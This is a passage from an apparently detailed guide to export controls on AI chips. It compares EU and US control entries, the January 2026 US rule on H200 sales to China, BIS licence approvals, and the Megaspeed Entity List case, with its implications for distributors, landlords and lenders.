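Since 2025, entry 3A501 has included chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. An update in force since 20 November 2026 added data centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 to below 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The controls also cover computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain the listed chips. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) advises companies to compare their product records with the new list, since each addition creates a licence requirement.

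TNW wrote in August 2026 that the EU list did not cover advanced AI accelerators. This was already wrong for the H100.

Entry 4A003 is older and covers high-performance computers. It sets a limit on "adjusted peak performance", which is based on calculations with 64-bit numbers. AI models mostly use shorter numbers, so a server can be fast for AI and still fall below the limit. Exporters have to check both entries.

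**Where the EU and US limits differ**

The EU entry does not cover chips between 1,600 and 6,000 TPP if their performance density is below 5.92. The US rules control many of these chips under 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

| Chip | US entry | EU entry 3A501 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, TPP 15,832 | 3A090.a | Listed since 2025 |
| Nvidia A100, TPP 4,992, density about 6.0 | 3A090.a | Listed since 20 November 2026 |
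| A data centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 5 | 3A090.a | Not listed |
| A data centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 4 | 3A090.b | Not listed |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming chip with a TPP of about 5,285 | 3A090.a | Not listed |

The A100 has a die of 826 square millimetres, and 4,992 ÷ 826 is about 6.04, just above the new density limit.

Suppose a distributor in Hamburg wants to send Shanghai a server containing the chip in the third row. If the server is subject to the EAR, the distributor needs a US reexport licence. It doesn't need EU authorisation under 3A501, but it must still check 4A003, the encryption controls and the rules for unlisted goods. German customs may therefore let the server through even if the distributor is breaking US law by shipping it without the US licence.

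EU and US rules also treat sales inside the EU differently. A Dutch distributor that sells an H100 server to a data centre in Germany usually needs no EU authorisation, because the server stays in the EU. Under the EAR the delivery is a reexport, and if the German company has a Chinese parent, it needs a US licence under the headquarters test.

**Unlisted goods under Article 4**

An exporter needs an authorisation for unlisted goods if its national authority tells it that they are or may be intended for one of these uses:

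- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without permission.

An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority and wait for its decision. The regulation does not treat every AI server for China as suspicious.

It is also doubtful whether the military part covers China. The regulation counts embargoes imposed by certain formal decisions, including Council of the EU decisions and binding UN Security Council resolutions, but the EU's arms embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration by European leaders. An exporter with a possible military customer in China should ask its national authority rather than rely on its own reading.

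Member states may apply a stricter test. In Flanders and Wallonia, two of Belgium's regions, an exporter needs an authorisation as soon as it has grounds for suspecting an Article 4 use, according to the European Commission (2026). A distributor in Antwerp may therefore need an authorisation because of a suspicion that would not require one in another member state.

Member states can also add goods to their own control lists. Article 10 then allows another member state to require authorisation for the same goods (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). The Hamburg distributor should therefore check the German list and ask whether the German authorities apply any other member state's list.

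**End-user checks and penalties**

An exporter applying for an individual export authorisation normally has to provide an end-use statement. The EU regulation has no equivalent of BIS's list of questions about a data centre's owners, power supply and customers. A company that already collects this information for BIS can use it to support its EU application.

Each EU member state sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A distributor with warehouses in Rotterdam and Hamburg therefore has to check both Dutch and German law.

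### The three systems compared

| | Taiwan | Thailand | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are AI servers listed? | Not yet for their AI chips. The ministry plans to add them | Ask the Department of Foreign Trade to classify the model | Yes, if the chip meets the limits in 3A501 or the computer meets those in 4A003 |
| Where is a permit needed? | For listed goods, nearly everywhere. For restricted parties, whatever the destination | Depends on the classification and the suspected use | Everywhere outside the EU, though general authorisations cover some exports |
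| Is there a catch-all? | Yes, since 2004 | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction | Yes, under Article 4, with stricter versions in some member states |
| What must the seller show about the end user? | A government certificate or a written assurance from the buyer or end user | Enough to rule out a weapons use | Normally an end-use statement |
| What is the penalty? | Up to five years in prison, a fine of NT$3 million or both | Prison and fines under the 2019 Act | Set by each member state |

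## The January 2026 US rule: conditions for selling some AI chips to China

Since 15 January 2026, exporters have had a realistic legal way to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip that appears in several of the US smuggling cases. Before then, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for any data centre chip this powerful. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Exporters still need a licence, which BIS can refuse.

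President Trump had announced the policy on 8 December 2025, with a 25% fee for the US government, according to JD Supra (2026).

### Which chips qualify

A chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. It must also be below two limits:

- a TPP of 21,000;
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

DRAM is the memory that holds the data a chip is working on, and bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between that memory and the chip. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data, especially when it runs a large language model. BIS counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving some memory outside the package.

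| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | No, it exceeds both limits |

The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. BIS evidently chose the limits to fit the MI325X, whose TPP is less than 1% below the TPP limit. The B200's TPP is about 70% above that limit, so slower memory alone would not make it eligible.

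A manufacturer cannot design a new chip just below the limits and sell it only to China. The chip would not have been on sale in January 2026, and its allowance would be zero because the cap depends on US sales.

### Which shipments qualify

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse reexports, exports from other countries and in-country transfers, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. A distributor in Singapore with unsold H200s therefore cannot use the rule to ship them to Shanghai.

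The rule also does not help a Chinese company that wants the chips outside China. BIS might license H200s for the company's data centre in Shanghai, but it applies a presumption of denial to exports to its subsidiary in Malaysia.

### What the exporter must show about US supply

The exporter tells BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It must also provide evidence on three points:

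- The exports will not delay any US customer's order, existing or new, for any of the exporter's advanced chips.
- Foundries will not use capacity for the Chinese orders that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for US users.
- The aggregate TPP sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the aggregate TPP shipped to US customers for the same product.

If US customers have received one million H200s, for example, those chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 billion. Up to half that amount, 7.9 billion or 500,000 H200s, could go to China. The US total covers shipments from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so later US sales raise the limit only for later applications.

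An independent distributor would struggle to prove any of this, because normally only the manufacturer knows the total US sales and the foundry's plans.

### How the laboratory test works

An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must:

- have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there;
- not be under the control of a restricted-country company;
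- have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party, and earn nothing from the sale except its fee;
- have the expertise to measure the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and "interconnect bandwidth", the speed of its connections to other devices.

The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip, but it chooses the sample itself. It then certifies that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS before shipping. An exporter can apply for a licence before the test if it commits to providing the certificate.

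BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they tell BIS that they have chosen another.

The test would reveal whether an exporter had labelled B200s as H200s, but not who will use the chips. A BIS press release (2026) describes the test as covering "performance and security", but the rule lists only technical capabilities and functions.

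### Which remote users the exporter must name

Many buyers will rent out the chips' computing power, so BIS wants to know who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must list every intended remote user that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

No one may have remote access if they are on the Entity List, are a military or military-intelligence user, or are developing missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

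Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 8,000 H200s and plans to rent them to four customers.

| Customer | Does it go on the list? | Can it use the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| A carmaker in Guangzhou with no military business | Yes, because it is in China | Yes, if BIS grants the licence |
| A games company in Singapore with a parent in Hangzhou | Yes, because of its parent | Yes, if BIS grants the licence |
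| A Japanese bank with Japanese owners | No | Yes, if it passes the cloud company's own checks |
| A university in Xi'an that is on the Entity List | The cloud company must turn it away | No |

The rule sets no timetable for updating the list, although a cloud company's customers change all the time. An exporter should therefore ask BIS to state in the licence what happens when the buyer signs up a new Chinese customer.

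If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its remote users may transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop them from publishing the weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese AI companies do with their models.

### Which duties fall on the exporter and which on the buyer

| Condition | Exporter | Buyer or its data centre |
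|---|---|---|
| US supply and the 50% cap | Provides the figures and evidence | Nothing |
| Laboratory test | Hires the laboratory and sends BIS the certificate | Nothing |
| KYC procedures | Obtains a description and sends it to BIS | Checks its own customers |
| Remote users | Sends BIS the list | Supplies the names |
| Prohibited users | Confirms that there are none | Keeps them off the machines |
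| Model weights | Verifies that the buyer will comply | Controls who receives the weights |
| Physical security | Describes it to BIS | Protects the site |

The exporter makes the certifications, but for those in the last five rows it relies on information from the buyer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns of "certification risk" partly for this reason. An exporter should compare the remote-user list with the site's contracts.

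### Why the 25% charge is an import tariff

The January rule imposes no charge. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government instead collects a tariff when the chips enter the United States.

The tariff is based on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports on national security grounds. It uses the same performance limits as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

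H200s come from Taiwan and would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. The New York Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) calls the detour an "unusual arrangement" that lets the US government collect its 25%. The detour also makes the shipment an export from the United States, as the January rule requires, and allows the laboratory to test the chips there.

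The tariff applies to the value of the imported chips, though news reports often call it a share of Nvidia's revenue. On a chip with a customs value of $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500.

### The licences BIS has granted

Licensing records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

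The approvals include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, while the other three received all they requested, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military, and together they received 31% of the approved chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called that share "astonishing". Only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the licences. Being on the Pentagon list does not in itself rule a company out under the January rule, which refers to the Entity List and to BIS's own definitions of military users.

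BIS approved a company called New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers, but The New York Times found that its listed address in Beijing was an empty office with wires hanging from the ceiling. New Matrix's owners have ties to an investment fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024. Its empty office and minimal online presence resemble the warning signs that BIS gave sellers in May 2025.

BIS's handling of the conditions has also drawn criticism. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified in December that he had shown Kessler's draft conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, who suggested edits. It is unclear whether BIS adopted any of the edits, according to The Straits Times'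 *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

### Why few chips reached mainland China

By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first known deliveries in August.

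By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to use domestic chips. It approves H200 imports case by case and requires companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Hong Kong is the alternative, but it doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

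Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November (Reuters report in CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $35,000 per chip, that would buy about 69,000 H200s, so most of the 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong figure were either not yet recorded as sales or had arrived in some other way.

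On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China. Nvidia has not explained why or said whether the halt is permanent, according to the Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who has since returned as chief executive, told Congress on 1 December that US companies should be able to compete in China within national security limits.

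The halt is Nvidia's own decision. Two days later, when BIS's separate controls on data centres outside China took effect, the Commerce Department was still citing the January rule as the basis for its H200 licences.

### Do lawful sales reduce smuggling?

A company that can buy H200s openly has less reason to pay a smuggler. Reuters' reporting on prices gives this argument some support. Chinese buyers turned to intermediaries when lawful supply was limited, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier.

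But lawful sales would reduce smuggling only for chips and buyers that can get a licence. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, sold for more than 20 million yuan, and buyers cannot get them through the January rule. The US government also cannot increase lawful supply if China blocks the imports.

Kessler and Huang defend the sales mainly on other grounds. Kessler says they will strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang argues that a ban would push China to develop its own chips, while sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

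Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replies that China will build its own chip industry either way and that US sales give it "a big boost" in the meantime, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). China's import limits support his first point, since they show that the government is trying to avoid dependence on US chips even when it could have them.

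### Can anyone check the conditions inside China?

BIS can check US sales figures and laboratory certificates within the United States. It has to rely on the buyer's answers, and on visits that need the Chinese government's cooperation, to find out who uses a server in Shanghai. Model weights are even harder to monitor, because anyone with access to the file can copy it.

Liza Tobin, who was China director at the White House National Security Council under Trump and Biden, doubts that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing enough to make sure buyers follow the licence terms. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave some reason for that doubt when lawmakers asked him about reports that New Matrix and another Chinese intermediary might be smuggling fronts. He questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five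 Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Such diversion matters under the January rule because a civilian buyer in China may not pass the chips, or remote access to them, to the military.

According to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s from a local supplier in October 2026 for about $123,000. The university does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001. It had also rented servers with H200s under contracts awarded in January.

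These purchases show that a blacklisted university can buy or rent H200s from Chinese suppliers without dealing with an American company. A licensed buyer that wanted to resell its chips would have a ready market. The purchases do not prove that anyone broke a licence condition. The January contracts came months before the first known licensed deliveries, so their chips probably arrived by another route, and the October records do not show where the two chips came from.

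Some members of Congress want a say over the licences. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (The Business Times). Two House committees were pressing for new export-control legislation before the end of the year, according to *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (EconoTimes, 5 December 2026).

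## Megaspeed: a large chip buyer on the Entity List

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented out the computing power, much of it to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of the hardware went to China. On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

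### How much Megaspeed bought

In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov traces Megaspeed to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore.

Bloomberg's review of trade records put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware at about $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Reuters later found $13.3 billion of contracts in the company's internal documents, as Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports. The second figure comes from contract approvals, some of which amended earlier agreements, and does not measure deliveries.

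Some of the largest entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so the systems were probably whole racks rather than single servers.

Reuters could not tell from the documents who used the computing power, and found nothing in them showing that hardware reached China. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally at the time, so large contracts with Apex are not by themselves evidence of diversion.

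### From the first inquiry to the listing

The Commerce and Justice departments published a joint statement about the investigation on 17 November 2026, which Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* quotes at length. With the listing added, the main dates are:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
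| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singapore police visit the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| After the visit | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six other companies |

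On an earlier visit, in September 2024, a BIS official found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes at a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* (in Arabic). Officials worried that someone would ship the hardware on after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

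Unopened boxes are ambiguous, because any data centre has some while it is installing servers. A second visit a few weeks later, with a list of serial numbers, could have shown whether the same machines were running.

**Why the listing took so long**

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but the Commerce Department "has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The End-User Review Committee makes the formal decision and can add a company by majority vote. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and its other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury.

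The departments have not explained the delay. One reason may be that a public listing can warn suspects during a criminal investigation. But BIS had also stopped adding anyone to the list in October 2025. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that the list loses value when it stops growing, because procurement networks keep switching to new intermediaries. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

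The departments said they were issuing their joint statement partly to correct inaccurate reports. Nvidia's board has since set up a committee to oversee export-control compliance.

### The seven companies and the stated ground

BIS made the additions in Federal Register document 2026-23999, which took effect on 23 November and was due for publication two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names the companies and the countries under which BIS listed them.

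| Company | Listed under | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The cloud company under investigation |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | A subsidiary of Alibaba and a customer of Megaspeed |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | A subsidiary of Megaspeed |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Reportedly a subsidiary, but it denies any equity link |
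| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | A subsidiary of Megaspeed |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | A subsidiary of Megaspeed |

Distributors should search for the names under every country on the Entity List. "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, but BIS lists PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, so a search limited to Indonesian entries could miss it. BIS also lists "7Road International" as an alias of the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies.

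BIS's stated ground is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced computing products to unauthorised users or uses. It does not find that any diversion has taken place, and the test that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set out in an earlier listing rule does not require such a finding. The test requires reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

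This is far less than prosecutors need for a conviction. BIS also does not have to publish the facts it relied on. According to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, it is unclear what findings led to Apex's listing.

### What a supplier may no longer send

Anyone sending the seven companies any item subject to the EAR now needs a BIS licence, even for ordinary goods on no control list, such as a US-made office printer or power cable. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

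The licence requirement applies when a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. A distributor therefore needs a licence if Megaspeed will receive the servers, even if the invoice goes to an unlisted trader.

**Goods already on the way**

Suppliers have 30 days to complete shipments that were in transit when the listing took effect, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Counted from 23 November, that period ends on 23 December 2026. It normally covers only shipments that were lawful before the listing. Many shipments of controlled servers were already unlawful because the November 2026 rule had taken effect four days earlier.

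Suppose three consignments were on their way to Speedmatrix in Malaysia on 23 November:

| Consignment | Can it go ahead without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Office computers that left the United States on 20 November | Yes, if they arrive by 23 December |
| H100 servers that left Taiwan on 20 November | No. They already needed a licence for Malaysia |
| H100 servers that left Taiwan on 18 November | Possibly. The November 2026 rule has its own 30-day period for goods in transit, which ends on 19 December |

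In each case the supplier must also have no knowledge that someone will divert the goods.

### Landlords, maintenance firms and lenders

A listing does not ban all business with a company, freeze its assets, or outlaw hardware it lawfully received earlier. Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026, in German) makes the same point but notes that suppliers must check each transaction. The table applies this to companies that already deal with a listed company.

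| Company | What it can generally still do | What needs a licence or could break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord or colocation operator | Rent out space and supply electricity and cooling | Giving the tenant a replacement server or network switch that is subject to the EAR |
| Maintenance firm | Inspect and repair lawfully supplied equipment | Fitting new parts or supplying software updates that are subject to the EAR |
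| Lender | Collect repayments on an existing loan | Financing a purchase when it knows that the supplier lacks a required licence |

The middle column no longer applies once a company knows that someone supplied the equipment in breach of the EAR. The listing is based on risk, so it does not by itself prove a breach, but it gives a landlord a good reason to ask the tenant for its purchase records and to count the servers.

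An operator should also settle in advance who may remove the equipment if the tenant leaves. Sending controlled servers to another listed company would need a licence, and BIS's default would be to refuse it. Selling them to an unlisted Malaysian company would usually need a licence too.

**The equipment pledged to Apex**

As a creditor, Apex has the same problem. In an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex as security for certain obligations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex would ordinarily expect to claim the equipment, but any of it subject to the EAR would then be going to a company on the Entity List.

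Apex would have needed a licence to take controlled servers even before the listing, because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but the licence requirement depends on where it has its headquarters. A bank without Chinese owners would be in a better position, but it might still be unable to resell pledged servers quickly enough to recover its money.

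### Does the listing cover chips made in Taiwan?

Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the H200 approvals, wrote that the listing had "ZERO effect" because BIS had left out a footnote, a claim BIS rejects.

**What the footnote does**

A listing normally restricts only items that are already subject to the EAR. BIS can extend it by adding a numbered footnote to a company's entry. The footnote applies a special foreign direct product rule, which makes certain foreign-made goods subject to the EAR when the company is involved. According to Mondaq, the rule for footnote 5, which concerns chipmaking equipment, applies if the seller knows that the company is a party to the transaction or that the goods will go into something the company makes or orders.

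Footnote 4 does much the same for goods used in advanced computing. McGuire points out that BIS had applied Footnote 4 to Chinese companies it listed earlier over their access to AI processors. None of the seven companies' listings carries the footnote, and nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan.

**Controlled chips**

The separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already covers controlled chips worldwide, so a supplier needs a licence to send Megaspeed an H100. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reaches the same conclusion. McGuire's conclusion would follow if a chip made in Taiwan were outside the EAR until a footnote made it subject to them.

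BIS spokesperson Thomas Wackman said that exporting any advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chips were made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. This is true of controlled chips unless BIS grants a licence. The listing changed less than it may seem to, because Megaspeed had already needed a licence for controlled chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand since 19 November.

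The listing still tightens the controls on these chips. BIS now reviews licence applications with a presumption of refusal, and the licence requirement also applies to the companies in other countries. If Megaspeed opened a data centre in Japan, for example, a supplier would need a licence to send it even one controlled server.

**Other hardware**

McGuire has a better case on less powerful equipment.

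| Item for Megaspeed | Subject to the EAR without the footnote? | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server assembled in Taiwan | Yes, under the advanced computing rule | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| Network switch made in the United States | Yes, because of its origin | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| Weaker chip or network switch made in Taiwan, with little US content | Often not | None if it is outside the EAR, although footnote 4 might have covered it |

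This gap matters because a large AI data centre needs a lot of network equipment, though that equipment is of limited use without the controlled chips. It is unclear whether BIS left out the footnote deliberately or by mistake.

Suppliers should not treat the missing footnote as permission. Before sending a listed company a foreign-made switch, they would have to check the switch's US content and how it was made, and a mistake could lead to a penalty.

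### The companies' replies and how to contest a listing

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business", complies with US export controls and has hired a US law firm to verify this independently. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Her departure has little bearing on the listing, which concerns the companies and their future conduct as well as anything that happened while she was in charge.

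Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". Alibaba intends to pursue "all legal avenues". Even if true, the denial does not fully answer BIS, which relied on the risk of diversion. To rebut the claim of risk, Alibaba would need to explain what Apex was paying for, where the hardware is and who controls it.

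**Asking to be removed**

A listed company can write to the End-User Review Committee and ask it to remove or change the entry. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can block the request.

BIS can remove companies from the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 26 Entities* describes a company with entries under six countries that BIS removed after the company made significant reforms to its governance and business. For Megaspeed, comparable evidence of reform might include a full server inventory, open to inspection, and a verified customer list.

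**Going to court**

In June 2026 Alibaba sued the Pentagon for listing it among companies linked to China's military. Alibaba argued that the Pentagon had given too little evidence or explanation and had violated the company's constitutional rights (Gökce, 2026, *China's Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*). In late October a federal judge ruled in Alibaba's favour and blocked some of the restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

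That victory may not help Apex much. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the law that US courts usually apply when reviewing government agencies. A company challenging the Entity List generally has to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than arguing that it gave poor reasons.

### Companies that a listed company owns

BIS named Megaspeed's subsidiaries individually because a listing does not currently extend to them automatically. A listing covers the named company and parts of it that are not legally distinct, such as branches, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). A new Megaspeed subsidiary would therefore not be on the list.

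A rule that BIS published in September 2025 would change this. Under the Affiliates Rule, or "50% rule", the restrictions on listed companies would also apply to any foreign company in which they hold 50% or more, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that BIS would add the stakes of different listed companies together. Suppose A and B are listed and a distributor receives an order from an unlisted buyer:

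| Who owns the buyer | Would the 50% rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|
| A owns 30% and B owns 20% | Yes, because the stakes add up to 50% |
| A owns 49% and appoints most of the directors | No, because the rule counts ownership and not control. The distributor should still investigate |
| A owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer | Yes. The rule also covers the holding company, so all of its 50% counts, although A's own share works out at only 30% |
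| A owns all of the buyer, which is a US company | No, because the rule covers only foreign companies |
| An unlisted parent owns both A and the buyer | No, because the restrictions pass from owner to subsidiary and not between sister companies |

Because of the last point, the listing of Apex would not spread to Alibaba or its other subsidiaries. If several listed companies own the buyer, the buyer is subject to the strictest requirements that apply to any of them, even if that owner has the smallest stake. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) notes that these requirements include any foreign direct product rule.

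**Is the 50% rule in force?**

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026, a day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) confirms that BIS has not changed the rule, which will return automatically unless BIS acts. National Law Review says it returns on 10 January, but the word "through" in the extension suggests the 11th. A distributor with deliveries due that week should be ready for the earlier date.

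Lawyers also disagree about what applies during the suspension. The rule added Red Flag 29, which applies when a seller knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but doesn't know how much. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that sellers must still resolve this red flag during the suspension. That advice is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) notice, which suspended all of the rule's changes to the EAR.

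The distributor should still ask about the stake, because an unlisted customer may be ordering for its listed owner. If the distributor knows this, it needs a licence even without the 50% rule. For controlled chips, the distributor also has to identify the customer's ultimate parent under the headquarters test.

### When a supplier stops selling first

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list 17 months before BIS listed the company. The joint statement does not give Nvidia's reasons. A supplier can cut off a customer on suspicion alone, without a public notice. The Legal 500 advises companies that depend on one source of chips to plan for such a cut-off as a business risk.

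A supplier's list binds only that supplier, so server makers and distributors may keep selling Nvidia's chips to the same customer if nobody tells them about it. McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and asks whether Nvidia's list covered Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The Commerce Department did not address either point in the joint statement, according to RedState.

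Distributors cannot look up a manufacturer's private list, but they can ask the manufacturer whether it has refused to supply an end user or any of its affiliates. A refusal would be a red flag, even if the customer isn't on any government list. So would a large order placed with a small reseller by a company that used to buy directly from the manufacturer.

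## The November 2026 US rule on remote use of chips in data centres

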